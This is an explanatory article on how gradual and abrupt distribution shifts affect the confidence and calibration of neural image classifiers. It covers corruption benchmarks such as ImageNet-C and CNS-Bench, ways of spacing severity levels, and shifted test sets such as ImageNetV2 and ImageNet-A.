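# Gradual and abrupt distribution shifts in evaluating the uncertainty of image classifiers

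## What gradual and abrupt shifts are for an image classifier

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or dog, healthy or diseased, or one of a thousand kinds of object. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled examples. The network also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which people use to make decisions. A screening programme can send low-confidence scans to a radiologist, and a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low. This works as long as a confidence of 0.9 means the same thing on today's pictures as it did on the pictures the developers tested. But pictures change when fog comes down, lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners, or objects appear that belong to none of the listed classes.

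Researchers call some of these changes gradual and others abrupt, and they test for them in different ways. Both terms are less precise than they sound. This matters most for the classifier's confidence, so it helps to explain first where the confidence comes from.

### From image to confidence

The last layer of the network turns an image into one number per class, the logit. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher one means more support for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox,

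p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog) + exp(z_fox)),

where z stands for a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a photograph produces the logits 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The answer is "cat" with confidence 0.84. Now suppose that blurring the photograph lowers the cat logit to 1.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, so the answer is still "cat", but with confidence 0.55.

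Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so −7, −9 and −10 would give the same 0.84 as 3, 1 and 0, even though every class has far less support. The probabilities also always add up to 1, so with K classes the confidence can never fall below 1/K. A classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" must give one of them at least 0.5, whatever is in the picture.

A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of predictions that are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), who give this example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network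 closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was considerably higher than its accuracy.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier which ignores the image and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. On a collection that is half cats and half dogs, it would give "cat" a probability of 0.5 for every image, which matches the share of cats but doesn't help tell them from dogs.

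Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the images it is measured on. The "80 out of 100" is counted on a particular set of 100 images, and a well-calibrated network can be badly calibrated on a different set even if none of its internal settings have changed.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of images a classifier learned from and the distribution it is tested or used on. If p(x, y) is the probability of image x with label y in training, and q(x, y) is that probability in testing or use, there is a shift whenever q differs from p. A single foggy photograph is not a shift, and a foggy week is at most a small one if fog was common in the training set.

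In the blog post *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which accompanied the paper of the same name, Snoek and Nado (2020) give blurry camera lenses and degrading sensors as ordinary causes of shift. They also mention networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose accuracy varied widely at hospitals not included in training, partly because hospitals take and process the images in subtly different ways.

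"Gradual" and "abrupt" can refer to how strong a corruption is or to how suddenly it starts, and both usages are reasonable. CIFAR-10-C is a standard test set made by applying fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to small photographs at five strengths. *GEM-FI* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating uncertainty, uses these images at all five strengths and calls the corruptions "gradual". *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) takes fog and four other corruptions from the same collection, switches each one on at full strength, holds it for 40 update steps, and calls the shift "abrupt".

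### How far, how fast, and whether any class is still right

The distinction between gradual and abrupt shifts mixes three separate questions: how far the images have moved from the training images, how fast they moved, and whether the list of classes still contains the right answer.

Severity is the usual measure of how far a corruption shifts an image. In the standard benchmarks it runs from 1 to 5, with 0 for the clean image. A *gradual shift*, in the sense useful for building test sets, is one whose strength a tester can raise in small steps while the underlying images and their labels stay the same. An *abrupt shift* replaces one set of images with another, with no steps in between, and may be small or large. Neither term describes how quickly the shift happens over time.

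Change over time is also called *drift*. Gradual drift spreads over many images in a stream, and sudden drift is complete from one image to the next. People who study data streams use "gradual" and "abrupt" for this speed, and the better definitions in that field separate speed from size. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its duration as the time between the two. A drift is abrupt if its duration is below one limit and major if its magnitude is above another, so an abrupt drift can be minor. The paper's definition of gradual drift limits the change within any short period but not the total. If the limit is 0.01 per minute, on a distance that runs from 0 to 1, the distribution can still move nearly 0.6 in an hour of gradual drift.

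Even within that field, the terms vary in meaning. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) use "gradual" only for a period in which old and new kinds of data alternate and the new kind becomes steadily more common, as when a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time. They call continuous change, such as slowly thickening fog, "incremental".

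The speed of a shift does not affect a fixed network's output for a given image, because the network processes each image separately. It returns the same confidence for the same foggy photograph whether the fog thickened over an hour or in one second. Speed matters when part of the system depends on earlier images, such as a monitor that averages over the last thousand images or a classifier that keeps updating itself.

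Shifts also differ in whether the correct label is still on the classifier's class list. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate label-preserving shifts, which many papers call covariate shifts, from new-class shifts, and illustrate them with a classifier for apes and bears. In a label-preserving shift, an ape of a breed missing from the training set still has the correct label "ape". Corrupted images, scans from another clinic and satellite pictures from another season also keep their labels. In a new-class shift, the image has no correct label on the list, whether it shows another animal, such as a meerkat, or something unrelated to animals, such as a house number.

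The answers to the three questions combine fairly freely:

| Case | How far | How fast | Is a class still right? | What one wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog thickens over an hour in front of a traffic camera | From nothing to severe | Slowly | Yes | Confidence that falls along with accuracy |
| A thin smear gets on a lens overnight | Mild | At once, between the last evening image and the first morning one | Yes | A small drop in confidence, or none if accuracy holds |
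| A hospital installs a new scanner | Unknown until someone measures | At once | Yes | Confidence that matches accuracy on the new images |
| An airplane appears before a cat-or-dog classifier | Far, with no dial to set | At once | No | A signal to abstain |
| An animal missing from the class list spreads past a wildlife camera over several years | Far, for each such image | Slowly, as such images become common | No | A signal to abstain, more often each year |

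The smear is abrupt and mild. The fog ends up severe, and it gets there in steps too small for anyone to notice.

Scanner changes are a difficult case because they may matter even when a person cannot see their effect in the images. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that new scanner hardware or an update to the image-processing software can shift a disease classifier's scores, so that a fixed cut-off falls in the wrong place, even when the classifier still ranks sick patients above healthy ones as well as before. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, examined 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and found that the performance of one commercial system varied considerably across three devices. *Diagnostic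 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system went into a trial deployment at 12 sites in the English health service, a distribution shift made it necessary to reset the threshold.

### What the confidence ought to do

When a shift leaves the correct label unchanged, Snoek and Nado ask that uncertainty rise in proportion to any decrease in accuracy. If fog cuts accuracy from 90% to 70%, average confidence should fall from about 0.90 to about 0.70, and the classifier should stay calibrated throughout the shift. If a smear on the lens doesn't reduce accuracy, confidence should not fall, so an uncertainty score that jumps at every unfamiliar texture would not meet this condition.

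When an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, there is no accuracy for the confidence to match. The useful signal is then a warning not to use the answer, and confidence provides this only imperfectly. Snoek and Nado ask whether a cat-versus-dog classifier shown an airplane would assign a low probability to each class. A softmax classifier cannot, because its probabilities must sum to 1. Its best available output is 0.5 for each class, which is also the right output for a photograph so blurred that it could show either animal. A system that has to tell these two cases apart needs some other uncertainty score, meaning any number computed for an image that should be higher when the prediction deserves less trust.

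Ovadia and colleagues tested label-preserving shifts and new classes separately. For the first, they ran networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, on images with 16 types of distortion at five intensities each, and measured accuracy and calibration at every intensity. For the second, they showed the CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers. No prediction on these images could be right, so they measured only how confident the networks were and how widely they spread their probabilities. Calibration generally worsened as the distortions grew, but the paper's more lasting contribution may be its use of different measurements for the two kinds of shift.

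Even when a shifted image still belongs to a class the network knows, the network's confidence may not fall as much as its accuracy. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to name broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on subtypes left out of training. With 25 broad categories from ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. To test whether any equal loss of accuracy would have the same effect on confidence, Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes, adjusting the severity of each corruption until it lowered accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9.

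Their explanation is that a network responds to visible damage in an image but fails to detect novelty in an image that looks normal. They ran the matched comparison on a single architecture, trained from scratch, so the exact gap may not carry over to others, but accuracy fell further than confidence on all five architectures they tried. Confidence also fell too little under corruption, dropping about 19 points on the ImageNet categories while accuracy dropped about 30.

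The matching also exposed a weakness in severity as a measure of distance, since the lowest level is not necessarily mild. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, only 3 of the 15 corruptions could be matched to the new subtypes, because even at severity 1, most of them reduced accuracy more than the unseen species did.

### Ambiguity in the image and lack of knowledge

A classifier can have two kinds of good reason to be unsure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a coin flip and a foreign word. Nobody can predict heads with more than 50% certainty before the coin lands. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the second is called epistemic,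 from the Greek for knowledge.

For a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the image, such as an animal so blurred that cat and dog would both be reasonable answers however much the model was trained. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, as with a sharp photograph of a hairless cat when every cat in the training set had fur. Suppose ten networks are trained on the same examples. If all ten assign a probability of 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog, that looks like ambiguity. If five assign 0.99 to cat and the other five assign 0.99 to dog, the average is still an even split, but the disagreement between networks suggests that the training examples didn't determine the answer.

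Gradual shifts, such as rising blur, and abrupt ones, such as new classes, do not correspond one-to-one to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Fog can raise both kinds of uncertainty, because it destroys detail that no training can recover and also makes images look unlike the training set, which training on foggy images would partly fix. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the often-repeated claim that only epistemic uncertainty grows away from the training data is misleading. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the standard estimates of the two were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods. The "aleatoric" estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the "epistemic"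 ones did.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one allows to change. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so adding a thermal camera might make it possible to classify scenes that fog hides from an ordinary one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data from the usual source removes the epistemic uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way does. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that the split is a modelling convention. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises the argument of the split's defenders, who largely accept this but reply that the terms work well enough once one states whether more data, more features or a richer class of models is allowed.

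That seems the right way to use them, and it makes the airplane easier to categorize. A million more photographs of cats and dogs would not help the cat-or-dog classifier with it, and neither would a better network with the same two classes. The system needs pictures of other things or a way to decline to answer. Most people would still call its uncertainty epistemic, since the network has never seen an airplane.

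## Building test images of rising severity

To test a classifier under a gradual shift, a tester applies one corruption, such as blur, to labeled photographs at settings from weak to strong, and runs the classifier on the images at each setting. Since nothing else changes, any difference in accuracy or confidence must come from the corruption. Choosing the settings is the hard part, and most people leave it to a benchmark, often without looking at what the benchmark contains.

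### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard series, ImageNet-C, which is made from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 versions of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four families. The noise corruptions are Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of photons) and impulse noise (from bit errors). The blur corruptions are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital corruptions are contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, a smaller edition made from CIFAR-10.

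Severity is only a position in a list of five preset settings. The lists are in the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released, not in their paper. For Gaussian noise, the code adds a random number to every pixel. The standard deviation of these numbers in ImageNet-C is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the standard deviation of the weights is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 pixels. CIFAR-10-C has its own lists, with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for Gaussian noise. These steps get smaller as severity rises, while those in ImageNet-C get larger.

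Some corruptions also vary from image to image at the same severity. Each image gets its own fog cloud, for instance, because real fog varies. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Someone who regenerates the noise in memory without compressing the images will test on slightly different images from the published ones.

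The corruptions differ a lot in difficulty. AlexNet, an early network that serves as the reference, gets 43.5% of clean images wrong. Averaged over the five severities, its error rate is 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. To keep the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier relative to AlexNet:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates).

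ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, scores 57% on brightness and 83% on impulse noise. These scores correspond to average error rates of about 32% and 77%.

Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's error is 76.7% of AlexNet's, but only because ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's clean error, the figure rose to 105%, meaning that corruption added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. A test of uncertainty also needs the clean images (severity 0), because confidence should fall with accuracy from that starting point, and a single average over severities 1 to 5 can't show whether it does.

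### Spacing the levels by visible damage

Five preset settings leave parts of the severity range untested. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the size of these gaps on a scale based on what a person can still see.

Their scale rests on visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing formula for image quality. VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the corrupted image and divides it by the amount the same viewer could extract from the original. To do so, it splits both images into patterns of different sizes, treats the corruption as a weakening of those patterns plus some noise, and adds a further dose of noise to represent the limits of human vision. The result is 1 for an untouched image and close to 0 when nothing useful is left. It can exceed 1 if the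 change makes the image clearer. Shen and colleagues define the visual change between an image x and its corrupted version x′ as

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′)),

so that 0 means no loss and 1 means a total loss. In their example, a trace of frost on a photograph gives 0.005, and two heavier coats give 0.71 and 0.96.

To build a test set, the researchers randomly choose a photograph and a setting from the corruption's whole range, apply the corruption at that setting, and compute Δv. They sort the resulting images by Δv into 40 bins between 0 and 1 and compute the classifier's accuracy in each bin. Then they fit a smooth curve to these accuracies, constrained to fall as Δv rises. The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every degree of damage counts equally. A tester can change the weights, for example to favour heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

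Shen and colleagues counted how many bins held at least 20 images, for ImageNet-C and for their own test sets:

| Corruption | Share of the damage range in ImageNet-C | Share with randomly drawn settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
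| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images almost all have a visual change of at least 0.5, so they test hardly any mild noise. This can affect comparisons between networks. Two versions of a network trained with NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on these images, but the newer version did better over the full range of visual change.

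Random settings work less well for shot and impulse noise, as the lower figures show. The strength of these two corruptions rises exponentially with the setting, so settings drawn evenly produce few mildly damaged images. The remedy is to plot visual change against the setting, choose the amounts of damage to test, and read the settings off the curve. Shen and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for filling all 40 bins, but it should take little time for eight or ten levels.

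They also tested 7,718 people recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals, covering 14 corruptions. Their accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, which for noise came at a visual change of about 0.8. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, although the three best networks beat people on Gaussian noise once the visual change passed 0.85.

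People's accuracy didn't depend on which of four kinds of noise was used, or on which of five kinds of blur. Networks were more sensitive to the kind of distortion, and most handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that one kind of noise can stand in for others that look like it.

VIF works only for distortions that change pixels in place, not for rotation or stretching, which move an image's content without destroying it.

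### Generating snow, fog and painting styles

Snow in ImageNet-C is a pattern laid over a finished photograph, whereas real snow also settles on the ground and on the object. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real snow by generating its images with Stable Diffusion. This is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text description. Asking such a model for "a pelican" and then for "a pelican in heavy snow" gives two pictures, often with different layouts, and none with intermediate amounts of snow.

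To get the steps in between, Dünkel and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to the model's own weights. (The technique is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.) If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter, the model runs with

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where the scale s is the severity dial. They trained the adapter for pelicans and snow so that adding it pushes pictures of pelicans towards pictures of pelicans in heavy snow. With s at 0 the model draws its usual pelican, and larger values bring more snow. Starting from the same random noise each time keeps the scene similar. The adapter also stays off for the first quarter of the steps, which largely determine the layout.

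The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six are weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting, pencil sketch and tattoo. Each pair of class and shift needed its own adapter, and the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours. The finished set has 32,028 images at each of six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

At a high scale, the pelican may vanish. Dünkel and colleagues remove such images with four automatic checks. Two use CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a text, to compare the image with a description of its class. The other two compare the image with its version at scale 0, one using CLIP's image features and the other using those of a different network, DINOv2. They discard an image if it fails at least two checks. On images labelled by hand, this filter removed 88% of those that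 no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter using only CLIP's text comparison removed 90% and 36% respectively. Wrongly discarded images tend to be difficult to classify, so a filter that discards many of them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Without any filter, classifiers look less robust than they are. In a user study of the final set, about 1% of the images did not show their class.

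With a dial this fine, a tester can ask when a classifier first gets a particular image wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point, the smallest s at which the prediction for the image X(s) differs from its class c:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }.

If a classifier recognises an eagle at severity 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. Failure points are spread over the scale for snow, but most fall around 1.5 for the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch at that point to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, that label is reasonable, and the shift no longer cleanly preserves the original one.

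The ranking of the classifiers can also change as severity increases. This table gives the accuracy of three networks, averaged over the 14 shifts. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and its two versions differ in training.

| Network | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
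| ViT-B/16, trained as part of CLIP | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

The CLIP network starts 4 points behind ResNet-50 and finishes 9 points ahead. Some of this lead may come from the filter, since three of its four checks rely on CLIP and tend to keep images that CLIP recognises. But the order of the networks also changed with severity when Dünkel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels, without a filter.

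An adapter for snow may change more than the snow in a generated image, because the diffusion model learned from web images in which snow tends to appear with other things. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by weather and other conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary OOD-CV photographs stayed at about 95% accuracy on the generated images up to a scale of 1.5 and then declined, but it did worse on the real bad-weather photographs than on any of the generated ones. They attributed this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image size and quality. That is plausible, but it also means that a scale of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any known amount of real snow.

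### What mild levels reveal about strong ones

Testing would take much less work if good results at mild severities carried over to stronger ones. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this on MNIST handwritten digits. They added noise at ten levels, raising its standard deviation by 0.08 per level, up to 0.8. They trained many networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness, then picked the networks that did best at level 4.

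At level 5, many of them failed. Small networks with ordinary training dropped from 77.8% accuracy at level 4 to 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Larger ResNet-50 networks fell from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8% over the same levels. The ranking of the training methods also changed between neighbouring levels. Among small networks, the CAD method led Mixup at level 4 (94.1% to 93.2%), but Mixup was ahead at level 6 (69.2% to 58.6%).

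Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the image two of the networks relied on. The one with ordinary training used small local details, which noise destroys early, while the one trained with CAD used the overall shape of the digit. Both work equally well on clean images, so testing on those doesn't reveal the difference.

Good performance at strong levels doesn't guarantee good performance at mild ones either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled all the noise levels in between. But training on the most strongly rotated digits could make networks worse at slight rotations. With CIFAR-10 photographs darkened to imitate low light, training on the darkest level reduced accuracy at mild levels and even on clean photographs.

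The mildest level can be a problem too. Li and colleagues took CLIP's version of ResNet-50, trained only a new final layer on clean digits, and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same digits. The two were about equally accurate on clean images, but at the first level of noise, the gap in favour of the network trained from scratch grew by more than 40 percentage points. Gaussian noise is probably rare among the web images that CLIP learned from.

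Most of these experiments used simple images, and all of them measured accuracy, not confidence. But confidence should track accuracy, so if a classifier's accuracy drops 30 points between neighbouring levels, its confidence should drop just as suddenly. Researchers can detect a failure to do so by testing at levels on both sides of the drop, but they will miss it if the test ends before the drop.

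### What can go wrong with a severity scale

**The steps between severities may be unequal.** A simple way to check is to measure peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared difference between the clean and corrupted images, in decibels, and lower values mean more damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) measured PSNR on 500 images from each of several series. For motion blur in CIFAR-10-C, the values at the five severities were 27.8, 24.4, 22.7, 22.7 and 21.4 decibels. Severities 3 and 4 are practically the same, so a plot of confidence against severity will go flat between them, and readers could easily mistake this for stability in the classifier. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the ImageNet-C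 corruptions in PSNR and two other ways and also found uneven steps.

Noise levels are easy to space evenly. Each step of 3 decibels multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.41, giving, for example, 0.032, 0.045, 0.063, 0.089 and 0.126. Other corruptions need adjustment by eye or by measurement. KADID-10k, a dataset for research on image quality, uses settings that were tuned by hand until quality seemed to fall in roughly equal steps, then checked with 30 ratings per image. According to *DistortBench* (2026), which reuses these settings, the standard deviations for Gaussian blur are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Gaussian blur at severity 3 in KADID-10k therefore has the same width as Gaussian blur at severity 1 in ImageNet-C.

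**The same severity level can change an image by different amounts, depending on the corruption.** Zhang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 14.4 decibels for the mildest fog in ImageNet-C and 24.7 for the harshest JPEG compression, so fog at severity 1 changes the pixels far more than JPEG compression at severity 5. They tried to avoid such mismatches in six new corruptions that imitate faulty sensors, such as dead pixels and lost scan lines. They set severity 1 to about 25 decibels and severity 5 to between 12 and 14, with a further target for structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images. They still warn that corruptions at the same severity may not be equally difficult.

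A lower PSNR does not always mean that an image is harder to classify. At severity 5 on ImageNet, a large patch covering part of the image gives a PSNR of 11.8 decibels, and Gaussian noise gives 13.4, so the patch does more damage by this measure. But the three CLIP-based classifiers tested were right on 47% to 54% of the patched images and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones. The visible part of a bird is often enough to identify it, while noise affects every part. SSIM ranks the two corruptions in the same order as the classifiers' accuracy, with 0.67 for the patch and 0.17 for the noise.

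Even within one type of corruption, pixel distance doesn't determine how hard an image is to classify. The noisy images in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) are much closer to the originals than ImageNet-C's noisy images at severity 5, with a mean distance of 58.8 compared with 99.3, yet they reduce the classifiers' accuracy more. To test whether confidence responds better to one corruption than to another, it is fairest to compare settings that cause the same loss of accuracy, as Su and colleagues did when they compared corruption to unseen subtypes.

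**A stronger distortion may make images easier to classify.** *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) studied prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, here 95%. The test images included MNIST digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees. As the angle grew to about 120 degrees, the sets contained the right digit less and less often. Beyond that, they contained it more often again and became shorter, probably because a 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down. Sideways shifts had a similar limit. Pixels pushed off one edge came back at the other, so on images 28 pixels wide, the largest possible shift was 14 pixels, and a shift of 20 to the right was the same as one of 8 to the left. With brightness, a setting that washes out a bright photograph may make a dark one clearer.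 Averages hide this difference, but the tester can see it by plotting a few images separately.

**The right label may no longer be visible.** *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object, and low accuracy on such images is not a fault. Checking whether people can still name the object is a cautious test, because an image that fails it may still contain enough information to classify. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the best networks recognised objects in noise that defeated most people. Rotation can make the label itself wrong. An upside-down 6 is a 9, but a confident "9" would count as an overconfident error.

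**The training images may have included similar corruptions.** Many networks learn from images that their developers have deliberately altered, a practice called augmentation. If the alterations resemble the test corruptions, the results reveal little about how the network handles unfamiliar ones. *A simple way to make neural networks robust* describes merely adding noise during training as a strong baseline on ImageNet-C. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on only about 12,000 images that included glass blur, and its average accuracy over the full range of glass blur rose from 46.8% to 64.7%. The usual sign of overlap is a large gain in one family of corruptions, such as noise, with little change in the others. To avoid this overlap, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions and to say so if they do. For tuning, they supply four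 extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

### A procedure for building a series

1. List the conditions the camera will meet and choose corruptions that imitate them. If these are unknown, take at least one from each of the four ImageNet-C families. Compare the list with the classifier's training augmentations, and report any overlapping corruptions separately.

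2. Use the same photographs at every level, including severity 0. For noise, keep the same random pattern for each photograph and change only its strength, so that differences between levels don't come from a new draw.

3. Run the dial through its whole range on a few hundred photographs and measure the damage, with VIF for changes to pixels in place. For rotation, use the angle and stop before symmetry sets in.

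4. Read off eight to ten settings that are evenly spaced in damage, starting with damage that is barely visible. Run the classifier once on a separate set of photographs, and add levels wherever its accuracy falls steeply.

5. Show a sample from the strongest levels to several people. Where most of them can't name the object, keep the level if it is useful but report it separately. For generated images, do this at every level.

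6. Before looking at any confidence values, check that measured damage rises at every step and that no two levels are nearly the same.

7. Report accuracy and confidence for each corruption at each level, next to the measured damage. If others need to compare results, run the standard five severities of ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C as well, using the published image files.

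## Choosing test sets for an abrupt shift

An abrupt shift has no dial to turn, so the choice of the new images largely decides what the test measures.

Test sets for an abrupt shift either keep the classes the classifier was trained on or contain new ones. Sets with the same classes, such as new photographs, drawings or scans from another hospital, test whether confidence falls when accuracy does. Sets with new classes test whether an uncertainty score flags images that the classifier cannot label correctly.

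### Test sets that keep the labels

The mildest change is to collect new test images by the original procedure, as ImageNetV2 does for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.1 does for CIFAR-10. Even this lowers accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) cites a drop of 11% to 14% from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 across a wide range of networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so the new images are not simply harder to recognise.

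Other sets change the style or the viewpoint. These are the usual choices for an ImageNet classifier, with most of the sizes taken from *Prompting without Panic* (2025):

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by the same recipe | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
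| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ObjectNet | Objects rotated, on varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints | 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes |

DomainNet sorts pictures of the same kinds of object into photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, so a tester can train a classifier on one style and test it on another.

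ImageNet-A needs special care because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, selected from a large number of downloaded, labelled photographs. When Taori and colleagues ran many networks on it, those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing. Above ResNet-50's level, each further point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The set is hard for ResNet-50 and similar networks, but its images are not necessarily far from the training images. ResNet-50's own accuracy is close to zero by construction, so almost any confidence in its predictions will count as overconfidence.

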